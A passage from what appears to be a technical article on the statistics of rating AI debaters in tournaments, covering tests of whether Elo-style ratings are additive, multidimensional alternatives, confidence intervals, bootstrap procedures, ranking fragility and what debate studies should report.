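| Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5-Turbo bo8 | GPT-3.5-Turbo bo4 | 62.1% | 55.6% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude 2.1 bo16 | Claude 2.1 bo4 | Claude 2.1 c2 | 55.6% | 58.7% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude 2.1 bo4 | Claude 2.1 c2 | Claude 2.1 bo1 | 58.7% | 54.4% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo bo4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo bo2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo bo1 | 57.9% | 58.3% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
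| GPT-3.5-Turbo bo8 | GPT-3.5-Turbo bo4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo bo2 | 55.6% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo bo16 | GPT-4-Turbo bo32 | GPT-4-Turbo bo8 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo bo32 | GPT-4-Turbo bo8 | GPT-4-Turbo bo4 c8 | 50.9% | 57.3% | 58.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo bo8 | GPT-4-Turbo bo4 c8 | GPT-4-Turbo c16 | 57.3% | 54.4% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo bo4 | Claude 2.1 bo8 | Claude 2.1 bo4 c8 | 51.5% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 53.4% |

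The predictions are close: the largest miss is 3.7 percentage points, or 28 Elo points, and chance error in three matches of this size is about 18 to 25 Elo points. None of the nine sets forms a cycle when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judges the same debates, either.

The direct result falls short of the prediction in seven of the nine sets, and the average shortfall over all nine is 1.5 points. This could be a real effect, because long gaps shrink by a larger proportion than short ones if a judge decides some verdicts by position or by which answer sounds likelier. But sorting debaters by their results also produces some shortfall, because it makes the gaps between near-equals look larger than they are. The sets also share matches, so one lucky result can affect two predictions.

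Fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to all 40 matches is a better test, because it also uses loops of four or more debaters. The fitted ratings miss the observed win rates by 0.8 percentage points on average. The largest miss is again for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose best-of-4 version won 62.1% of the time against its one-draft version, compared with a predicted 65.0%. In the six most lopsided matches, with rating gaps above 100 points, the favorites don't consistently win less often than predicted, which counts against judge errors compressing large gaps.

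X² is about 23 if the 1,164 verdicts in each match are treated as independent. With 40 matches and 19 free ratings, there are 21 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would give an X² of about 21, and the 5% threshold is 32.7. The verdicts are not independent, though. The judge read every debate twice, which lowers the true X², while the side swap makes win rates steadier than coin flips, which raises it. The result is still good evidence that a single scale describes this tournament well.

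Arnesen and colleagues' tournament provides a weaker check. Their ratings predict the 82.5% win rate they report for the fully trained model against the untrained one, to within rounding. If they also derived the 82.5% from Elo scores, the agreement would be automatic. Even if they counted wins directly, the figure covers one pair of checkpoints from one training run, where a cycle would be surprising.

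A side experiment in the same study is more informative. Arnesen and colleagues trained versions of their debater with different rewards, one based on the logarithm of the judge's confidence and another on the log-odds. Both versions debated the same three opponents, so each opponent gives a separate estimate of the gap between the two versions.

| Opponent | Win rate of the log-odds version | Win rate of the logarithm version | Implied lead of the logarithm version |
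|---|---|---|---|
| Model before debate training | 76% | 79% | +30 |
| Model trained on win-or-lose preferences | 71% | 67% | −33 |
| Model rewarded with the confidence itself | 42% | 41% | −7 |

If ratings are additive, the three estimates should agree. The first two are 62 points apart and have opposite signs. If each match covered the main tournament's 433 questions, chance would typically separate them by about 38 points, so the disagreement is suggestive at most. Still, it shows that results against a single opponent can establish little about which of two similar debaters is better.

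### Why a Swiss tournament is a weak test

Khan and colleagues' data passes the test, but the design made the test easy to pass because it included few closed loops of matches, the only places where additivity can fail. Their 40 matches contain 21 independent loops, compared with 171 in a full round-robin.

The Swiss format also pairs debaters of similar strength, and 34 of the 40 matches had rating gaps under 100 points. Different rating curves predict nearly the same results at small gaps, so these matches provide little evidence about which curve fits better. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, adding the log-odds predicts that A beats C 59.9% of the time, and adding the two margins over 50% predicts 60%.

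Cycles caused by style are most likely between debaters that argue differently, but the tournament has the fewest loops of matches among such debaters. Seven of the nine sets in the table contain versions of a single model, and the other two mix two models. Versions that differ only in the number of drafts probably argue in much the same way, so their near-perfect order is weak evidence about how different models would fare against each other.

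Adding a round-robin among one debater from each of the four models would fix much of this. It takes six matches and provides three independent loops, all between different models. The experimenter could leave these matches out of the fit and test how well the ratings predict them. The same tests would work on the split ratings, where 80 win rates and 39 free ratings leave 41 checks, but the published table averages the two sides.

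### Alternatives to one number

When a tournament fails these tests, the most direct remedy is to report a matrix of win rates for every pair of debaters. This requires no assumptions about how the results for different pairs are related. However, with Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters and 582 debates per match, filling the matrix would take 110,580 debates instead of 23,280. The matrix also doesn't give each debater a single measure of strength to plot judge accuracy against.

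Another remedy is to give each debater more numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo adds a term for cycles to the usual rating difference. In its simplest form, each debater has a rating *r* and a point (*x*, *y*) in a plane:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + (*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)

The last term is positive if *j*'s point is less than half a turn anticlockwise from *i*'s around the centre. Three equally spaced points on a circle of radius 0.68 reproduce the 60% cycle with all three ratings equal.

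Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results from eight Go programs (Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo). Three of the programs formed a cycle. The table compares the observed win rates with the two methods' predictions.

| Match | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
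| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The example shows that cycles occur between real AI systems, even in a game where Elo ratings are standard. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) likewise describes real games as usually having both transitive and cyclic parts. But the method's closer fit was almost guaranteed, because it uses three numbers per player and was tested on the same matches used to fit it.

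Bertrand and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by hiding 20% of the win rates in a range of games and predicting them from the rest. Their own method, the disc rating, gives each player two numbers. If the results are transitive, these amount to a strength *u* and a consistency *v*:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)

The stronger player is always the favourite, and a consistent player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably. This accounts for the example where the first player narrowly beats everyone. The disc rating predicted the hidden results better than Elo on average, with the largest gains in games known for cycles, such as Kuhn poker. On randomly generated results, extra numbers made predictions worse because the model fitted noise. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are harder to interpret than Elo when a game isn't transitive.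 In Khan and colleagues' tournament, two numbers per debater would mean fitting 40 numbers to 40 results, which would leave almost no data for testing them.

The third approach, Balduzzi and colleagues' Nash averaging, comes from game theory. Two players each choose a mixture of debaters, and each player's payoff is the average log-odds that their choice beats the other player's. At the equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mixture. A debater's score is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture, so it depends on how the debater does against the opponents in that mixture rather than against whoever happened to enter.

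Nash averaging solves a problem that cycles cause for Elo. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of C raises B's average log-odds and lowers A's, which puts B 400 Elo points above A even though A almost always beats B. Nash averaging still scores all four equally. This matters for debate tournaments, which often include many versions of one model. Khan and colleagues' tournament had seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo and seven of Claude 2.1. Extra copies don't distort Elo ratings if results are additive, so it is somewhat reassuring that their ratings fit the results well.

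Nash averaging also has drawbacks. It needs log-odds for every pair, so it requires a round-robin and fails when a debater wins every debate in a match. Its scores can also change sharply when the win rates barely change. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, an arbitrarily small change in the win rates moves the equilibrium from a mixture of two players to one player alone, and a third player's score falls by 1.5 logits, or about 260 Elo points. Sampling error could easily change the win rates by that much. If the results are additive, the equilibrium consists of the strongest debater alone, and the gaps between scores are the same as in Elo ratings. But each score then depends only on the match against the strongest debater, whereas an Elo fit uses all the matches.

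## Confidence intervals and the stability of ratings

Even when a single rating per debater describes a tournament well, each rating is estimated from a limited set of debates. Rerunning the tournament with new questions would change every rating a little, and many published gaps between debaters are small enough that these changes could reverse them.

### The standard error of a rating gap

Suppose two debaters meet in *n* independent debates and the first wins a share *p* of them. The win rate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A small change in the win rate changes the log-odds by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much, and one logit is 173.7 Elo points. Multiplying the three gives the standard error of the rating gap:

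SE = 173.7 / √(*n* *p* (1 − *p*))

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With 291 debates and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 20 points, so the margin is ±40 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many debates. Lopsided matches need more debates for the same margin, because a given change in the win rate changes the rating more.

| Margin (95%) | Debates needed at a 50% win rate | At 75% | At 90% |
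|---|---|---|---|
| ±40 points | 290 | 390 | 800 |
| ±20 points | 1,160 | 1,550 | 3,220 |
| ±10 points | 4,640 | 6,180 | 12,880 |

In Khan and colleagues' pooled ratings, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 has 141 points and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 has 79. If the two played 291 independent debates and the result matched that 62-point gap, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21 to 103 points. This would show that GPT-4-Turbo is the better debater, but its true win rate against Claude 2.1 could be anywhere from 53% to 64%. The best versions of GPT-4-Turbo were 3 to 6 points apart, and distinguishing a 6-point gap from zero would take about 13,000 independent debates.

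Results against other opponents also narrow the confidence interval for the gap between two debaters. In a round-robin among *m* debaters of similar strength, the gap between any two is estimated as precisely as if they had faced each other in *m*/2 times as many debates. Kenton and colleagues' 512 debates among five debaters therefore give a margin of about ±60 points for a gap between two aggregate ratings, on the usual 400-point scale. For the three hidden-text tasks alone, which supplied about 190 of the debates, the margin is about ±100.

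A Swiss tournament has fewer such connections. If two debaters are connected only by a chain of four equally precise matches, the variances of those matches add up, and the standard error of the rating gap between the debaters is twice that from a single match.

### How many independent results a match contains

Each match in Khan and colleagues' study had 291 questions with four verdicts per question, or 1,164 verdicts in total. The formula gives a margin of ±20 points with *n* = 1,164 and ±40 with *n* = 291. The correct margin depends on how strongly the four verdicts on a question are correlated.

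If each question's score is the share of its four verdicts that the first debater won, the standard error of the gap is

SE = 173.7 *s* / (*p* (1 − *p*) √Q)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the question scores and Q is the number of questions. The table applies this to an evenly matched pair and 291 questions.

| Behaviour of the four verdicts on a question | *s* | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
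| All four are independent | 0.25 | ±20 |
| The judge repeats its verdict when the order changes, and the two side assignments are independent | 0.35 | ±28 |
| The same debater wins all four | 0.50 | ±40 |
| The judge picks the same answer whoever defends it | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the debaters never affected the verdict, even though the result looks perfectly precise. Real matches mix these patterns, so the margin of error has to be calculated from the question scores.

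The fit of the Bradley–Terry model to all 40 matches gives a rough idea of the noise. Treating the verdicts as independent gave an X² of 23, where 21 is expected by chance, so the true margin of error for a match is probably between ±16 and ±30. This check misses errors that come from using the same questions in every match. A story that happens to suit one debater helps it against all its opponents, so its rating would be too high even though the results would still agree with each other.

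### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the observed data as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from it. For a tournament like Khan and colleagues', it would work as follows:

1. Draw 291 questions at random from the original 291, with replacement. Some come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. For each question drawn, take every verdict on it, from all 40 matches, both side assignments and both orders.
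3. Recompute the win rates and refit the ratings with the same method and anchor.
4. Store the ratings and anything else of interest, such as the gap between two debaters.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, sort the stored values of each quantity, and use roughly the 25th and 975th as the ends of its 95% interval.

Drawing verdicts one at a time would separate debates from their swapped counterparts, although it would be simpler. If the judge always picks the fuel leak over the mutiny, each debater wins two of the four verdicts on that question. A resample of individual verdicts could give one debater all four, which could not happen in the experiment with that judge.

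Resampling whole matches also works badly, because each debater played only four. In roughly a quarter of the resamples, at least one of the 20 debaters would have no matches.

A more cautious bootstrap resamples whole stories, because questions on the same story may favour the same debater. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story, so their 291 questions could come from as few as 59 stories. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* avoids the problem by using at most one question per article.

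The bootstrap is unreliable for very lopsided matches. If a debater wins 98 of 100 independent debates, about 13% of resamples contain no losses and give an infinite rating. A safer method is to compute an interval for the win rate and convert its ends to Elo points. The standard Wilson interval, which works well near 0% and 100%, runs from 93.0% to 99.5% here, or from about 450 to 900 points.

### What published intervals cover

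Khan and colleagues bootstrapped their ratings 1,000 times, and Kenton and colleagues did so 500 times. Neither group says whether it resampled verdicts, questions or matches, so readers can't tell whether the intervals are too narrow. For judge accuracy, Kenton and colleagues first averaged the two orderings of each question, which correctly treats the question as the unit of analysis.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gives 95% intervals for win rates. For the ratings, it tests the fitted model against the hypothesis that every debate is a coin flip, and rejects it with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This rules out the four debaters being equally persuasive, but does not show how precisely the gap between any two ratings is estimated.

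If each of the 145 questions counts as only one independent result per pair of models, the margin of error for a rating gap is about ±40 points. GPT-o3's 98-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is well outside that margin. GPT-4o led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 53 points in simultaneous debates but trailed it by 6 in sequential ones, a change of 59 points. The margin for a difference between two such gaps is about ±57 points, so the change is borderline evidence that debate format affects the models' relative ratings.

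The same paper's test for a second-speaker advantage has a related problem. It compares the second speaker's wins with the number expected by chance in 290 independent debates, which is 145, give or take 17. But the debates were held in pairs, two on each of 145 questions, and the judge often picked the same stance both times. If both models choose the same stance when they open, a judge who picks the same stance in both debates gives the second speaker either two wins or none. If this happened on every question, the chance range would be 145 wins, give or take 24. Most of the pairings were far enough from parity that this probably makes no difference.

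*Optimizing for Persuasion* shows how a confidence interval can mislead when it is computed by resampling the wrong units. The paper compares accuracy on training questions with accuracy on test questions, averaged over the 15 highest-rated prompts. For its 72-billion-parameter model with three questions in each set, it reports a gap of −7.1 percentage points, with an interval from −8.5 to −5.7. With only three questions, each one accounts for 33 points of accuracy, so an interval that narrow almost certainly comes from resampling the 15 prompts. It covers variation among prompts on those particular questions, and different questions could give a very different gap.

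Even a correct bootstrap over questions estimates only how much the ratings would vary with other questions from the same pool. It holds the judge and the prompts fixed, and a different judge can change both the gaps between ratings and their order. Prompts also matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament among four prompts for each of two models, and found that giving the debater a private space to think before writing substantially raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Adding a message in which the debater confirmed its assigned answer helped Claude 2.1 by reducing concessions. Some changes that worked for Claude 2 did not help GPT-4-Turbo, so a model's rank can depend on which model the experimenters tuned their prompts for.

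### Intervals for gaps, advantages and ranks

Studies usually draw an error bar around each debater's rating, but the size of that bar depends on which debater is the anchor. The anchor's rating is fixed at zero, so it has no error, and every other error bar shows the uncertainty in the gap between that debater and the anchor.

| Anchor | Margin for A | Margin for B | Margin for C | Margin for A − B if A's and B's errors were independent | True margin for A − B |
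|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | ±56 | ±56 | 0 | ±79 | ±56 |
| Average = 0 | ±32 | ±32 | ±32 | ±45 | ±56 |

The uncertainty about A's lead over B is the same in both rows, but the error bars overstate it when C is the anchor and understate it when the average is. With C as the anchor, luck in C's debates moves A's and B's ratings together, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. With the average as the anchor, the errors are negatively correlated, because a rise in one rating forces the others down.

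This is also why overlapping intervals do not settle whether two debaters differ. With C as the anchor, suppose A has a rating of 100 and B has 40. Their intervals, 44 to 156 and −16 to 96, overlap a lot. But the gap is 60 with a margin of error of about 56, so A is probably better. It is better to compute the gap in every resample and report its interval.

The correct-side advantage needs the same treatment, since it is the gap between two ratings of one debater. The calculation is simplest in self-play. If the judge is 76% accurate on 400 self-play questions, the advantage is 200 points, with a margin of ±40. A debater with 70% accuracy, also on 400 questions, has an advantage of 147 points. The difference of 53 points has a margin of about ±55 if the two results are independent. Testing both debaters on the same questions usually narrows that margin, but only if each bootstrap resample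 uses the same draw of questions for both. To test whether the advantage grows with debater strength, an experimenter can refit the trend line in every resample and report an interval for its slope.

To estimate the uncertainty in ranks, the experimenter sorts the debaters in every resample and reports the range of places each one takes. A debater whose 6-point lead has a standard error of 10 falls behind in about 27% of resamples, so ranking it first outright would hide a near tie. Testing every pair separately creates false positives. Among 20 equally persuasive debaters, about nine or ten of the 190 pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* corrects for this across its six pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences.

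### When the field changes

If one scale fits the debaters exactly, adding a debater does not change the true gaps between the others, but it can shift their ratings. For example, if ratings are anchored to their average, adding a sixth debater 400 points below the average of the first five raises all five by 67 points. If the scale fits only approximately, the gaps change too. A simple test is to refit the ratings with each debater left out in turn and record the largest change in any gap between the remaining debaters.

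Adaptive pairing adds uncertainty that the ordinary bootstrap misses, because the bootstrap resamples the results but keeps the schedule. In the first round of Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the best-of-32 version by 588 verdicts to 576. If seven verdicts had gone the other way, the best-of-32 version would have earned the point, and both debaters might have met different opponents in the next round. An experimenter can estimate this uncertainty by treating the fitted ratings as the truth and simulating the whole tournament, including the pairing rule, many times.

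Ratings can also change when a company updates the model behind a name, because matches from before and after the update then combine two debaters under one rating. Kenton and colleagues identify their GPT-3.5 debater by its dated version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which avoids the ambiguity as long as that version stays available. Models with downloadable weights are safer as long-term reference debaters.

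The problem is clearest in *Optimizing for Persuasion*, where the population changes in each of 20 generations. One of the original prompts, "You try to manipulate", survived unchanged for at least 15 generations. The table compares its rating with the highest rating among the other four Deception prompts the paper lists for the same generation. Differences were calculated before rounding.

| Generation | "You try to manipulate" | Best other Deception prompt | Difference |
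|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 484 | −2 |
| 5 | 586 | 623 | +37 |
| 10 | 622 | 620 | −2 |
| 15 | 628 | 645 | +17 |

The unchanged prompt gained 142 points without becoming more persuasive. The fitting procedure starts all ratings at 400 but does not tie one generation's scale to the next. The competing prompts also changed, and one family became worse by design. From generation 0 to 15, the highest rating among these prompts rose by 159 points, but the new leader was only 17 points ahead of the unchanged prompt, a lead that predicts a 52% win rate. Most of the apparent progress in this family was therefore a change in the scale.

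An experimenter can keep the rating scale from drifting by including several frozen debaters in every generation and holding their average rating constant when fitting the new ratings. One frozen debater would also work in principle, but any luck in its matches would shift every other debater's rating.

### Dropping a handful of results

Another approach is to find how little data must be removed to change a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* for leaderboards that use Bradley–Terry ratings, including Chatbot Arena. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the change.

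| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. Both votes were losses by the version that moved ahead, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on ratings because the Bradley–Terry model gives them a very low probability.

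A lead can be real and still be fragile under this test. In a close contest with *n* independent votes, a lead becomes statistically significant at about 1.96√*n* votes, and removing that many of the leader's wins erases it. That is 2% of the data with 10,000 votes and 0.2% with a million. On Chatbot Arena, however, removing two votes was enough to reverse the top two places. A lead that small is far below chance error, so the two models were effectively tied.

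Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, which leaves less room for near ties. They found that rankings from model judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those from people, which matters for debate because most rating tournaments use model judges. Ranking models by their confidence intervals did not eliminate fragility, since in some leaderboards removing a small share of votes was enough for the only model in first place to lose that position.

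A natural way to test the stability of a debate tournament's results is to remove whole questions, since each one affects several verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's best-of-16 version led its best-of-32 version by 12 verdicts, but the two are effectively tied, because removing four questions that best-of-16 won 4–0 would reverse the result. Claude 2.1's best-of-4 version beat its one-draft version by 230 verdicts, which is a solid result because reversing it would require removing at least 58 of the 291 questions.

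Selective reporting can distort rankings even when each rating has a valid confidence interval. According to Huang and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that private testing on Chatbot Arena let large developers publish only their best-performing versions. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 20 points, the highest rating will be about 30 points too high on average.

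Debate researchers can do the same thing by accident when they try many prompts and keep the winner. Khan and colleagues chose prompts in tournaments with 291 questions, apparently the same ones they used for the main ratings. They avoided this problem in their self-play accuracy results by using new questions, and playing the final matches on new questions would protect the ratings too.

### What a study should report

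The most useful data to publish is the full list of verdicts, each with the question, the story, both debaters and their assigned answers, the order, the judge and the judge's probability. For Khan and colleagues' main judge, this list would have 46,560 rows. Readers could use it to refit the ratings with another method, change the anchor, resample questions or leave out a debater. A table of average win rates for each match is enough to test additivity, but not to compute correct intervals, because it doesn't show which verdicts belong to the same question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* has a public repository with its data and code.

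A study should also describe its fitting method in full, including the scale constant (which differs between Kenton and colleagues' formula and Khan and colleagues'), the treatment of ties, the anchor, any regularisation, and the rule for choosing pairs. For the debaters and the judge, it should give exact model versions, dates, complete prompts and sampling settings, along with the number of prompts the researchers tried before choosing the final ones.

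A study should report rating gaps with confidence intervals as its main results, in a table of all pairs or at least for the comparisons its conclusions depend on. It should name the unit it resampled and list what the intervals leave out. If it claims that one debater is better than another, it should give the smallest number of questions whose removal would reverse the order. If it claims that the correct-side advantage grows with strength, it should give that number for the slope.
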